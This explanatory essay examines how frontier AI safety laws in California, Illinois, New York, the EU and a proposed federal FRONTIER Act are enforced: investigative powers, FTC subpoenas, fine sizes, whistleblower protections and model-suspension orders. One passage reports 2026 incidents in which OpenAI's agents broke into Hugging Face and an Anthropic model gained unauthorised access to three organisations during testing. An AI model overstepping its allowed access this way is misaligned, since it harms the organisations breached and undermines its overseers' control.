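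The Midas Project had no inside information. It compared OpenAI's framework with OpenAI's report on the model, and California requires large developers to publish both kinds of document. This supports disclosure laws, because an agency that waits for complaints from people who cannot see the evidence will miss many breaches, as New York City did with its hiring law. But outsiders can find only the breaches that show up in public documents. If a developer reports a score of 57% when the real score was 63%, nobody can detect the lie by reading the report.

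### What investigators can demand

In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under these laws. General state law lets California's attorney general subpoena documents and witnesses before deciding whether to sue. The Illinois attorney general receives incident reports and redacted audits but has no special power to inspect a developer or test a model. To find out a model's real test score, the Illinois office would have to use its general powers or sue first and demand evidence in court.

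Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to require a developer to hand over documents and answer questions, and to test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine a company for refusing access or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, even if the company broke no other rule. But the office is small. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety.

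The AI Office's first big test concerns incidents in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave documents to the office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss losses of control.

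*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers these incidents, which happened during testing, because the Act exempts research. The Commission's best counterargument is probably Article 55, which requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The exemption also applies only before a model goes on the market, so a developer could not easily claim it for tests of a model already on sale. If the lawyers are right, the EU can punish a developer for a badly written risk assessment but not for losing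 control of an unreleased model, which could be far more dangerous.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without a special AI law because it can already pursue unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

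The FTC's power covers voluntary promises as well as the documents that states require. A developer that moved its most ambitious promises from its legally binding framework into a voluntary policy would still risk an FTC case if it falsely claimed to follow that policy. The harder part of such a case is showing that the claim mattered to consumers. The FTC presumes that express claims matter, but a developer could reply that someone who uses a chatbot to write emails does not choose it for how it was tested for weapons risks.

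The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean the agency has found a violation.

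The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek large penalties if the company later breaks an FTC order. In 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent tests had found 53%. Workado accepted an order to stop making claims it could not support but paid no fine. Facebook accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, to settle claims that it had broken the order.

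### Fines and the chance of getting caught

An earlier version of California's bill set a maximum penalty of $10 million. The legislature cut this to $1 million after opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties in New York and Illinois of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

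| Maximum penalty | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million: each violation in California, the first in New York or Illinois | 0.2% of revenue | 0.005% |
| $3 million: each later violation in New York or Illinois | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| $30 million: FRONTIER Act (bill), a breach lasting 30 days | 6% | 0.15% |
| 3% of worldwide revenue: EU | $15 million | $600 million |

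The EU caps fines at €15 million or 3% of annual revenue, whichever is higher, so the smaller company's maximum could be slightly above $15 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

A developer that cares only about money compares the gain from a breach with the expected penalty:

expected penalty = fine × chance that the authorities detect and prove the breach.

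Suppose the larger company would lose $50 million in profit by delaying its release for a month to install the safeguards. If there is a 30% chance that Illinois would catch it and impose the maximum for a first violation, the expected penalty is

0.30 × $1 million = $300,000.

Even if detection were certain, the company would still gain by breaking its promise. If all three states imposed the maximum fines for both the release and the false statement, the total would be about $10 million. Better audits and more investigators cannot make up for fines this small.

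With the EU's maximum, the expected penalty is

0.30 × $600 million = $180 million,

and obeying the law pays whenever the chance of detection is above 50/600, or about 8%. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, though. If the actual fine were $60 million, the chance would have to be above 83%.

Fines set as a percentage of revenue are better than fixed sums because they affect large and small companies in proportion. However, they would be small for a laboratory with little revenue, even if its models were dangerous. The EU partly solves this with an alternative maximum of €15 million, and a law could also base fines on AI spending.

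### Reputation and access to markets

A developer may fear bad publicity more than a $1 million fine, but research on other industries suggests that this depends on who the breach harms. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimates that American companies that regulators had punished for misstating their accounts lost more than seven times as much from damage to their reputations as from all their legal penalties combined. But *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that when companies broke environmental laws, their share value fell by about the size of the legal penalties, so lost reputation seemed to cost them very little.

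The likely reason is that investors avoid a company that has lied to them, while a polluter's customers may not live near its factory. A frontier AI developer's breach could harm either its customers or outsiders. Business customers would probably leave a developer that lied about the security of their data. They have less reason to leave one that skipped a test of whether its model could help build weapons, since the victims would mostly be strangers. Legislators should not count on reputational damage to make up for low fines in that case.

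Losing access to a market is a much more certain cost. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company with $20 billion in revenue earned a fifth of that from one model in the EU, withdrawing the model for two months would cost it about $670 million in sales, more than the maximum fine. A credible threat of withdrawal could persuade a developer to fix a problem before the Commission finishes calculating a fine.

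### Whistleblowers

An employee could reveal that the model in the example had really scored 63%. California and Illinois protect "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer cannot punish them for a report if they have reasonable cause to believe that it reveals either of two things:

- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk;
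- the developer has violated the state's frontier AI law.

The protection applies only to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Illinois also protects reports to its emergency management agency.

The narrow definition of a covered employee leaves out people who might notice a breach. An engineer who runs the developer's computers might see that the weapons test never took place, but she is not covered because assessing safety is not her job. General whistleblower laws in both states may protect her if she reports a violation of the law, but they may not help if she reports a danger that breaks no rule. California also removed contractors from its bill, although an outside tester may know more about a model's dangers than most employees.

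Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and normally update directors and senior officers every three months. In Illinois, an officer or director accused in a report does not receive these quarterly updates. But anonymity offers little protection if only five people knew the test result being reported.

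In California, a whistleblower who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees (Latham & Watkins), but relief under the act is otherwise limited to injunctions (Regulatory Oversight, 2025). A researcher who lost $2 million in pay and shares would need another law to recover it. Adding compensation to the act would cost honest developers nothing and would make frightened employees more likely to speak up.

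The EU's rules are broader. Since August 2026 its general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. In some cases it also protects people who go to the press, for example if they first reported the breach through official channels and no action followed. The FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers, which is a serious omission because enforcing the bill depends on knowing what happens inside companies.

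On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

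The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the policies. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but it can use a confidentiality policy as an excuse to remove critics. Even if Korbak's account is accurate, California's act might not have protected him, because METR is not on its list of recipients for protected reports. Legislators who rely on outside assessors should add them to the list, at least for reports from staff who work with them.

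### Private lawsuits

Ordinary citizens cannot seek any of these penalties. The Illinois act explicitly creates no private right to sue, so a person harmed by a model would have to sue under other law, such as negligence. The developer's framework and test results could still be useful evidence in that lawsuit.

Illinois took the opposite approach with a 2008 law that lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but left enforcement to its attorney general. Illinois residents sued Facebook in 2015 over its face-recognition feature and won a $650 million settlement, which a judge approved in 2021. Texas did not sue the company until 2022, seven years after the private lawyers in Illinois, but it obtained $1.4 billion, which shows that a determined attorney general can win a large sum.

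Private lawsuits can also produce penalties out of proportion to the harm. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a company breaks the state's biometric privacy law every time it scans a worker's finger without proper consent. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated it might owe more than $17 billion. The next year the legislature limited workers to one award each.

For frontier AI, the main difficulty is that a broken safety promise often has no identifiable victim until something terrible happens. A law that let anyone sue over any breach would fix this but would also encourage developers to write even vaguer frameworks. Letting people sue over specific failures, such as a missing report, would encourage vagueness less because the law itself defines the duty.

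### Daily fines

Illinois charges a large developer $1,000 a day if it fails to file its statement of ownership and contacts, or fails to correct false information in it. For other breaches, the state's act sets a maximum penalty for each violation but doesn't specify whether a continuing breach counts as one violation or a new one each day.

The FRONTIER Act would count each day of a breach as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million a day. A developer that published its framework 50 days late could owe up to $50 million. The bill would also let state attorneys general who sign up for the scheme sue for these fines, so a breach could lead to a penalty even if federal officials ignored it.

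Daily fines work well when a company can end the breach at any time, because each day of delay costs it more. They do less to deter a false statement that the developer corrects the next day, after a successful launch. They could also ruin a small company, since a developer with $50 million in annual revenue would owe all of it after 50 days at the maximum fine. Courts could set a lower fine, but a cap based on the company's size would be more predictable.

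### Orders to stop a model

A government can fine a developer only after a breach, and no developer could pay for a catastrophe that cost $1 trillion. For the most serious dangers, a government therefore needs to be able to stop a model before it does harm. The penalty sections of California's and Illinois's laws provide only for fines.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order the suspension of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer was still training it or used it only internally. The order would normally also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by distilling the model into a smaller one.

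The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, usually after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an urgent case the order could come first. Suppose the developer receives one on 1 March:

- by 11 March it can ask for an expedited hearing;
- within 30 days of that request, by 10 April at the latest, the Secretary must decide, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order;
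- by 15 April, 45 days after the order arrived, it lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one.

A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at the time. Breaking either kind of order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. The court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Before the final order, courts could hear only constitutional objections. A company that earned $20 billion a year from one model could therefore lose about $2.5 billion in revenue over 45 days before a judge examined the evidence.

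This is a lot of power to give one politician, who might mistake an ordinary fault for an emergency or want to punish a company that had criticised the government. The bill limits this danger by requiring the Secretary to notify Congress within three days of any order, give the developer the information behind it if there is a hearing, and publish final orders with redactions. But it does not require provisional orders to be published, so a company could lose a model for weeks without the public learning why. Publishing a short notice of each provisional order would fix this without revealing dangerous details.

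The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Under the bill, officials who wanted to force a withdrawal because of such a risk would have to follow the steps above, which would give developers more protection than they have now.

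Senators have been working on a rival plan. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that a draft would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. If the power to block releases did not require an imminent catastrophe, the government could act earlier than under the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. The power would not apply to models that a developer used only internally, unless the final text covered internal use.
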